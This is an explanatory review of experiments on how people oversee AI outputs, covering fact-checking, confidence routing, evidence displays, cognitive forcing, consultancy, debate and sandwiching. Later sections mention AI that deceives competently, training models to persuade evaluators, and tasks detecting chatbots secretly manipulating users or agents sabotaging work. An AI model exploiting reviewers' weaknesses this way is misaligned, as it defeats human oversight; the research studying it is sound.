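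A rough calculation shows how this leads to both errors. Suppose the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participants' own. Out of 100 faces, the AI will be right and the participant wrong on about 29, and the reverse will be true on about 15. A participant who switches to the AI's answer in 30% of these disagreements, without knowing who is right, will accept about nine useful corrections, reject about 20, and adopt about four of the AI's errors. Accuracy then rises by a little over four points, as it did in the experiment.

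Urging such a person to trust the AI more would lead them to accept more of its corrections but also more of its errors. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this would reduce reliance loss but not discrimination loss.

The radiologists showed a similar mixture for a different reason, correlation neglect. They gave the AI little weight on average, but when it was uncertain, even a small weight could move their judgment in the wrong direction.

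### When discounting is sensible

The fact-checkers who overruled confident ratings were wrong to do so on average because the AI's probabilities were calibrated. A reviewer should discount a detector whose confidence stays high when its verdict is wrong, which could happen with the classifiers that Rettinger and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues' participants would have lost nothing by ignoring the labels, but they had no feedback to learn this from.

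A reviewer may also have evidence that the AI lacks. A fact-checker who finds the original document should give little weight to a model that could not search for it. Radiologists with the patient's history have a similar advantage over an AI that sees only the image.

It can be reasonable not to act on a verdict that is probably right if a mistake would do enough harm. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed lie, an investigator should accuse someone only when the chance of a lie is above 80%. If an AI estimates that chance at 70%, the investigator can accept the estimate as accurate and still have good reason to investigate further before accusing anyone.

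These reasons don't apply to a reviewer who simply feels sure. In the fact-checking experiment, the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy was especially large among those who said they had consulted no outside source.

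## Which parts of an AI's analysis help a human reviewer

A reviewer who sees only an AI's verdict and probability can do little except decide how much to trust them. An AI that has searched the web can also show the pages it found, the passages it picked out and its reasons. Jain and colleagues ran three waves of experiments to test which of these make people more accurate. They first posted their paper in October 2025 and have since revised it.

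The people in these experiments were less accurate than the AI, as in oversight of a stronger system. Trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers, so the researchers could score the results.

### The sentences and the AI checker

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example they wrote to represent the set, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements [phosphorus and nitrogen] act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

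The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations, works through a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims. A sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C becomes two claims, that they contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant share of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
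3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must appear word for word in the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

The AI's answer was the majority verdict of its valid runs (about 33 out of 50 on average), and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61. These scores were fairly well calibrated.

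### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave, 475 crowdworkers judged the sentences without AI help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about five ratings, and the majority rating was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then applied confidence-based routing, which Agarwal and colleagues also tested, and let the human majority decide every sentence on which the AI's confidence was at or below a threshold. The effect on accuracy is:

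gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

With a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%. The gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points, which raises overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Routing worked here because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy and because people had less trouble than the AI with the sentences it was unsure about. Human accuracy was about nine points lower on those 280 sentences than on the full set, while the AI's was 27 points lower. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one exact threshold.

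Better reviewers can improve this procedure only up to a point, because nobody checks the sentences where the AI's confidence is above the threshold. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on those sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the whole system would have been right only 93.5% of the time.

### What happened when people saw different parts of the analysis

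The second wave compared ten groups, with each participant in only one. One group had no help. The others saw different selections from the checker's output, such as its search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw a one-turn debate of two complete analyses supporting opposite verdicts. The instructions and the screens warned participants that the AI's material could be misleading.

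The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. "About" marks figures worked out from the paper's other results.

| What people saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
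| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, despite the warnings. Each effect was about 15 points. Because the AI was right on only three-fifths of these sentences, the effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

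Quoted evidence raised accuracy by eight points when the AI's verdict was right and did no visible harm when it was wrong. A quotation can settle a question even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The AI's selection of quotations seems to matter, because raw search results produced no clear benefit even though people spent longer on them than on any other display. Evidence-only help therefore isn't neutral. The AI still decides which quotations people see first, and a one-sided selection could mislead them even if the AI gave no verdict.

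It is less clear which part of the fuller displays caused the over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when a verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when people saw a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. However, on sentences the AI got wrong, estimated accuracy with the displays that had no significant effect was still roughly 53% to 57%, compared with 61.5% without help. Accuracy was about 53% with a verdict and a confidence score but no reasoning, so the data don't clearly separate the displays that mislead people from those that don't.

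People shown a debate did about as well as they would have without help. The debate was twice as long as any other display, so many participants may have ignored it, and nobody had trained the checker to argue both sides. Arguments about several legal categories looked much more useful in the moderation experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, but that experiment compared them with a single suggestion. In the debate experiment, people also did better with debate than with reasoning and one verdict when the AI was wrong (about 59% against 45%), but they did much worse when it was right.

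### How strong the case for evidence is

Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no help (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine displays with that baseline. If none had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this strong nearly a fifth of the time. The finding that quoted evidence does no harm when the AI is wrong is also imprecise. If its margin of error is similar to those of the other displays, the data can't rule out a drop in accuracy of about six points in those cases.

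A follow-up by Jain and colleagues gives the earlier result only mild support. They repeated three of the conditions with new participants and offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. People with evidence scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%. The difference is in the same direction as before, but it could be due to chance.

The bonus did not make people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict more willing to overrule it. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working without the AI from 61.4% to 67.1%, so trying harder helped. But people who saw the reasoning and verdict still scored only about 40% on those sentences with the bonus.

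To test routing with evidence, the researchers collected more ratings so that they could again use majority votes. The combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. This headline result overstates what the evidence contributed, because the 89.3% comes from the first wave, while the later run was open to everyone who had already taken part. When practised raters worked without help in the third wave, routing reached 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the two-point gain.

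### What changed once people had practised

In the third wave, people rated all 1,918 sentences with no help, with evidence, with evidence plus reasoning and a verdict, or with all of that plus the confidence score. Many had done the task before, or similar tasks for other teams. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

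Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the uncertain sentences. The fullest display lowered accuracy there from 74.1% to 70.0%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Routing still beat the AI alone whichever display people saw:

| What people saw | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
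| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

A plausible reason is that practised raters can find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations help them little, while a wrong verdict can still sway them. But Jain and colleagues did not assign people to practise, so the better raters may have been more likely to come back. People could also take part in more than one condition, so some in the group without help may have learned from analyses they had seen in another condition.

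A display that helps new reviewers may not help them a few months later. An organisation that tests its review tool only once, when reviewers are new, could easily keep a display that has started to do harm.

### Passages or explanations

Before the Google DeepMind study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people evidence with showing them an AI's explanation. In the experiment, 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements designed to fool others, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which was given the same paragraphs and was right about 78% of the claims.

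| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People were about as accurate overall with retrieved passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but when ChatGPT was wrong, the explanations made them less accurate than they were unaided. Jain and colleagues later found a similar pattern. Passages took longer to use. A reviewer could check about 24 claims an hour with them, compared with 59 with explanations. Passages also fail when the search does not find the right text, and for almost a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs retrieved lacked some of the evidence needed.

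Explanations for both sides removed most of the harm, but also much of the benefit. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a false claim. When asked to support the statement that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, it invented the ranking (he is fifth). In about a quarter of cases, its two explanations reached the same answer despite instructions to argue opposite sides, and participants just adopted that answer.

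When participants rejected a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim about Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that confirmed it. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often, giving reviewers fewer such clues. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, including any between passages alone and passages with an explanation.

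Two experiments from 2026 study similar questions, though neither repeats the Google DeepMind design. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 crowdworkers check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers planted plausible errors in 30% of the answers, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation that they were told came from a different AI checking the answer.

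| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 91% | about 74% | 85.7% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | about 84% | about 81% | 83.1% | 33 |
| AI explanation | about 98% | about 40% | 80.8% | 25 |

The first two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. People with explanations accepted almost everything, including most of the planted errors. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this problem, because the three accuracy figures do not differ significantly. People with explanations were also no less confident than the other groups.

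This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify each answer, although participants expected an independent check. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article. The presence of a second AI seems to have made the first more credible to them.

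Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found less harm from explanations. They showed 208 crowdworkers a claim, an AI's verdict and its certainty, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open on the same screen. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the AI explained its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty and 35.5% when it explained neither. These differences could be due to chance.

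Easy access to the evidence may have protected participants, but explanations led them to read less of it. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups with explanations.

Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than rejecting the AI outright.

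Evidence helps reviewers only if they read it. In a user study of commercial chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. Leaving out the AI's verdict may work partly because people then have no verdict to accept without reading the evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI, but still followed some of its mistakes.

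### When a verdict is worth showing

The second-wave results give a rough idea of when each display is best. Let *a* be the share of items on which the AI is right, and suppose that people's accuracy in each column of the table stays the same as *a* changes. Expected accuracy, in per cent, is then:

- **Evidence only:** 64 + 15.3*a*
- **Evidence, reasoning and verdict:** 45 + 41*a*
- **AI alone:** 100*a*

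Showing people the evidence works best until the AI is right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, it is better to accept the AI's answer without human review. Showing people the reasoning and verdict is best only between those two levels. Using the figures from Si and colleagues produces a similar range, from about 70% to 73%.

This is a simplification, because sentences that are easier for the AI are usually easier for people too. But it fits two other results. Routing beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74. Jain and colleagues also found that, on sentences where the AI was more confident, some fuller displays did better than showing only evidence, although the AI alone did better still. They tried varying the display by confidence level, but this did no better than using a single display.

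An organisation may have to let people decide every item, for legal reasons or because the AI's confidence is unreliable. If its AI is right 88% of the time, showing people the verdict gives higher accuracy by the formulas, about 81% against 77% with evidence only. But people then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which in some jobs matter most.

### Making people answer first

Another approach leaves the AI's analysis as it is and changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

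Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made others answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
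| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse in those cases than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, so people also rejected some good advice.

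Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works by itself. Making reviewers wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the AI's suggestion might work just as well.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for immediate suggestions. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. A company that chose its review tool by staff preference could therefore pick the one that misleads staff most.

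The benefit may depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among people who scored high on this trait, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups gained about the same amount on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient.

### Other reviewers and longer material

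Nearly all of these participants were crowdworkers, and none of the experiments tested professional fact-checkers. Professionals are probably more like the practised raters of the third wave, for whom evidence made no difference and the fullest display did harm, but this is a guess. Experts might also use the AI's reasoning better than crowdworkers can.

Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences because reliable labels were easier to get for those than for whole answers. A quotation can often settle whether such a sentence is correct, but the fault in a long answer may lie in what the writer left out or in how separate facts fit together. Irons and colleagues saw signs of this problem with answers that listed or summarised several points. On these, people given three paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than people given the full article, though the difference could be due to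 chance. Explanations also increased acceptance most on this kind of answer.

Jain and colleagues also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so their scores don't distinguish a rater who admitted to being unsure from one whom the AI had misled. This difference would matter in a newsroom, where an unsure rater would make another phone call but a misled one would publish the mistake.

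## Checking an answer after the AI has given it

In the experiments on evidence, the AI or a search tool usually supplied the passages that people read, but many reviewers have to find their own. They read the AI's answer, search the web for a while, find nothing that contradicts it, and conclude that it is probably right. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake if there was one.

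### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a reviewer looks for evidence against one of its answers. To keep the example simple, assume that a contradiction turns up only when the AI is wrong, and that it settles the question. Let *s* be the chance that the search exposes a wrong answer. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

P(AI right, given an empty search) = 0.75 ÷ [0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *s*)]

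| Chance that the search exposes a wrong answer | Justified confidence after an empty search | Average confidence across all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 79% | 63% |
| 50% | 86% | 43% |
| 90% | 97% | 10% |

A lay person who spends 20 minutes checking an AI's answer to a question about surgery may have a 20% chance of finding a mistake if there is one. If they were 75% sure the answer was right before they checked, finding nothing should raise their confidence to 79%. If they come away 97% sure, they are overestimating how likely their search was to find a mistake.

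The last column includes the searches that expose the error, after which confidence falls to zero. The average never rises above the starting 75%. The same is true of any evidence, as long as reviewers correctly judge how likely they would be to see it if the AI were right and if it were wrong. If research makes people more confident in wrong answers on average, they are probably misreading what they find.

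The guarantees for human checks in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A reviewer searching an unfamiliar field usually knows neither rate.

The way people search can make a contradiction even less likely to appear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes the "positive test strategy" of looking for things one would expect to see if one's hypothesis were true. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and the results fit the suspicion. The paper shows mathematically that if a source picks evidence to fit a person's hypothesis without their knowing, even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident with each new item but gets no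 closer to the truth.

In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. When an AI showed people random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When it chose sets to fit their current guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2", 8.4% did. A reviewer who takes search terms from an AI's answer may likewise find mostly evidence that fits it, even though the AI doesn't choose the results.

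### An AI that argues for its own answer

Researchers on scalable oversight often compare their methods with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and a person judges it. Experimenters usually assign the AI the right or wrong answer at random, so always believing the AI gives 50% accuracy, which is easy to beat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that this kind of consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

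In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested both versions, with AI models as the judges. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI now, since a chatbot normally argues for the answer it rates as best. It is also a harder baseline to beat. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a person who always believes it scores 75%, so an oversight method that scores 70% is worse than always believing the AI.

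Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. When Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in 2024, he suggested training the AI by rewarding it for convincing the evaluator, which would presumably make its wrong answers more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues tested a milder version, using an ordinary model without this training.

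### Twenty minutes of research on each question

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. In one, the freelancers had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by a single word. The researchers reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

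Participants first gave a probability for each answer, and at this stage they were close to guessing. They then read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched online for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final judgement. The instructions described the AI as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

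Half the participants also received six research questions per item, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the two questions marked high priority were about the exact meanings of the two words that differed.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
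| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research without AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The one-point difference between the two main groups could easily be due to chance. But individual scores varied so little that the research questions probably didn't raise scores by more than about one point, at least on these items. Participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total, assuming everyone used the full 20 minutes, and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

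The ten people without AI, who were recruited separately, had the same average but a much wider range. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone else. If the AI's answers had made no difference, the chance of both top scorers coming from the group of ten would be less than 1%. Seeing the answers may have pulled people towards the AI's accuracy, which would help weaker participants and hold back stronger ones. This explanation is tentative because the group without AI was small and participants weren't randomly assigned.

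### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Because participants gave three probabilities for each question, Recchia and colleagues could separate the effect of reading the answer from the effect of researching it. Even when GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants' confidence in it rose when they read it and again after they had researched it.

People had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Between their first and last judgements, their odds on the AI's answer grew by about twice the factor when it was right as when it was wrong. That comparison includes the effect of reading GPT-4's argument, so the research may explain only part of the difference.

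By the reasoning above, people who read their evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers, or at worst stay equally confident. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. But web pages on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong may by chance have been unusually misleading, in which case even careful readers could have become more confident.

The participants' own explanations support the first interpretation. One person, working on a question about hearsay (second-hand statements, which courts often exclude), decided that several exceptions allowed the evidence and wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that disputed the AI and felt the only possible conclusion was that it was right. Both treated finding no opposing evidence as support for the AI's answer. A third admitted to understanding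 little of a legal question and leaned towards the AI because it was usually correct. Deferring like this is sensible for someone who has learned nothing from the search. The researchers chose these comments as especially clear examples, so they do not show how common each kind of reasoning was.

Recchia and colleagues also suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's answer. But wrong answers usually contain a lot of true information. If a wrong answer makes five claims and only one is false, a reviewer who checks one at random will find it true 80% of the time. Confirming that claim is therefore no better evidence that the answer is right than a search that had a 20% chance of exposing the error and found nothing. It is even weaker evidence if the false claim is the hardest to check, because a hurried reviewer will probably check an easier one.

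The research questions should have directed people to the weak point in each answer, but often did not. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The proportion ranged from 22% for Lojban to 56% for surgery. Even among the research questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were judged likely to help. GPT-4 had made the mistakes itself, so it may have been unable to locate them.

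However, participants with research questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the others did when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the questions were slightly less accurate than those without (72% against 74%). The second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, showed no such difference. Confidence in wrong answers rose in that wave too, so a lack of effort does not fully explain the bias.

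### Searching for false news

Searching online can strengthen false beliefs even without AI. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct ratings. In one, about 1,000 people rated a false or misleading article, then searched online and rated it again. The share who called it true rose by 7.1 percentage points. Among those who had correctly rejected the article, 17.6% changed their rating to true. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed in the other direction.

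Some people came to believe an article they had rejected, which confirmation bias cannot easily explain. Aslett and colleagues point to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Low-quality sites copy stories from one another, so a search can find several pages that seem to confirm a false report. In their fifth experiment, which recorded people's search results, the increase in belief was concentrated among those who got lower-quality results.

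Searches do not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Their ratings were low to begin with, and good sources may also have been easier to find on that topic, but the result doesn't show which of these mattered. A reviewer of AI output is most likely to encounter a data void in a specialised field, where reliable pages are few and hard to understand.

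### Questioning the chatbot instead

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a version without web access. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. Three of the model's four initial answers were right. Half the participants also read an argument by the model for each possible answer, in effect a one-turn debate.

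The model alone scored 75%. People who could only chat with it scored 69%, significantly worse, even though the researchers had taught them ways to cross-examine it. Those who also saw the two arguments scored 73%. The difference between 73% and 69% could be due to chance, but in an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments clearly improved accuracy when the model's initial answer was wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues and Si and colleagues also found that arguments for more than one answer reduced the harm from wrong AI answers.

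Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the chatbot had started out wrong (38%). In 20 of these, the chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, put together information from several questions, or both. Lay people can therefore sometimes expose an AI's mistake by cross-examining it, but looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that deceives competently.

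Both experiments gave lay judges simple forms of help with two-choice questions, and both used models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues therefore do not generalize the results to all scalable oversight. They think experts might be less prone to the bias, and they did not test stronger methods such as longer debates or trained AI critics. Better research questions might also have helped.

### Why an earlier experiment succeeded

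These results were surprising because an influential experiment had found the opposite. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used "sandwiching", a design in which an AI is better at a task than the people overseeing it but worse than experts. The overseers try to get good answers from the AI without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with ones known to be correct.

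The experiment had two tasks, both using multiple-choice questions with four options. One used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The other used QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question on QuALITY, too little time to read the story. In both tasks they could chat with an Anthropic model.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
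|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by about ten points or more. But the experiment had only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each task because of their high unaided scores, 84% and 89%, which were above the average for people with the AI. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn when to trust the model. Overseers of a stronger AI would seldom have that feedback.

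Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked at how people had used the model. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.6 messages before correct answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest.

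Hard questions would produce long conversations and wrong answers whatever people's strategy was, so the transcripts don't prove this. But the strategy could easily produce a gain of this size. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the others. The AI is right on 70% of the questions that the person knows and on 60% of the rest. The person alone scores 55% and the AI alone scores 64%. A person who answers what they know and otherwise copies the AI scores 76%, close to the result on the exam questions. The improvement over the AI is:

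gain = share of questions the person knows × the AI's error rate on those questions

In the example, this is 40% × 30%, or 12 points. The strategy doesn't require anyone to evaluate an argument or notice an AI mistake on an unfamiliar subject. If a later model correctly answers every question the person knows and 80% of the others, it scores 88% alone. The person using this strategy also scores 88%, because all the AI's remaining errors are on questions where the person copies it.

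This also helps explain why people added nothing in Recchia and colleagues' own experiments. The researchers chose specialised questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, so they could contribute little from memory.

For the story questions, by contrast, the number of messages in the transcripts was the same before right and wrong answers (4.5). Participants had no prior knowledge of the stories, but they did have the full text on the screen. They asked the model for quotations that contained the answer, or picked out distinctive words from its replies, such as "radium gun", and searched the story for them.

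Their confidence was also more accurate on this task. With the AI's help, people's average confidence on the story questions was 75%, close to their accuracy of 76.8%. On the exam questions, their average confidence was 80% and their accuracy was 75.4%. An invented quotation is easy to expose when the whole text is available, so participants learned something whether or not they found the quotation. The freelancers checking GPT-4's legal answers could search the whole web, but often there was no page they could recognise as settling the question.

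## What the human adds as the AI becomes more accurate

In the exam-question example, the person stopped adding anything once the AI could answer every question the person could. How soon that happens in practice depends on how much knowledge people have that the AI lacks, and on whether anyone can tell which items require it.

Complementarity was unusual even with weaker AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Even in the second case, people with AI can do better than people working alone, as both reviewers did in the earlier image detector example.

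### A 19-point gap

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested the idea with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The researchers chose sources on which AI already did much better than lay people. The 420 online participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so even the "unassisted" answers may include some help from AI.

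The main analysis excludes one source, a set of short factual questions, because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. The researchers tuned their methods on part of the remaining data and tested them on 952 questions. The table compares the majority answer of up to three people with the AI's most frequent answer in 20 attempts.

| Type of question | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
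| Long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very hard expert questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Is this chatbot secretly manipulating its user? | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Is this AI agent secretly sabotaging its task? | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Is this chatbot defending a false answer? | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. The best confidence-based routing reached 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, or about four questions out of 952. The study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

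Routing failed mainly because the AI's confidence did not show which questions to send to people. Every version of the method kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions. On the three sources about deception, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right (an AUROC of about 0.50). Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence scores without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

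The researchers suggest routing by question type instead. All 12 web-search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed a single look-up, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better when it had to chain several facts together. In the manipulation transcripts, people noticed attempts to coax out personal details, while the AI noticed suspicious links. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers found them by reading a few items after they knew the answers.

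They also see a great opportunity in the sabotage transcripts, where people and the AI disagreed 60% of the time. Much of that disagreement may be guesswork, since two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree about 51% of the time. Of the 106 transcripts, 71 showed sabotage, so calling every one suspicious would have scored 67%, better than either the people or the AI.

### Two candidate answers or several smaller questions

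The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on the 46 questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose 17.4 points. On the other 76, it rose 5.3 points, though that estimate is uncertain.
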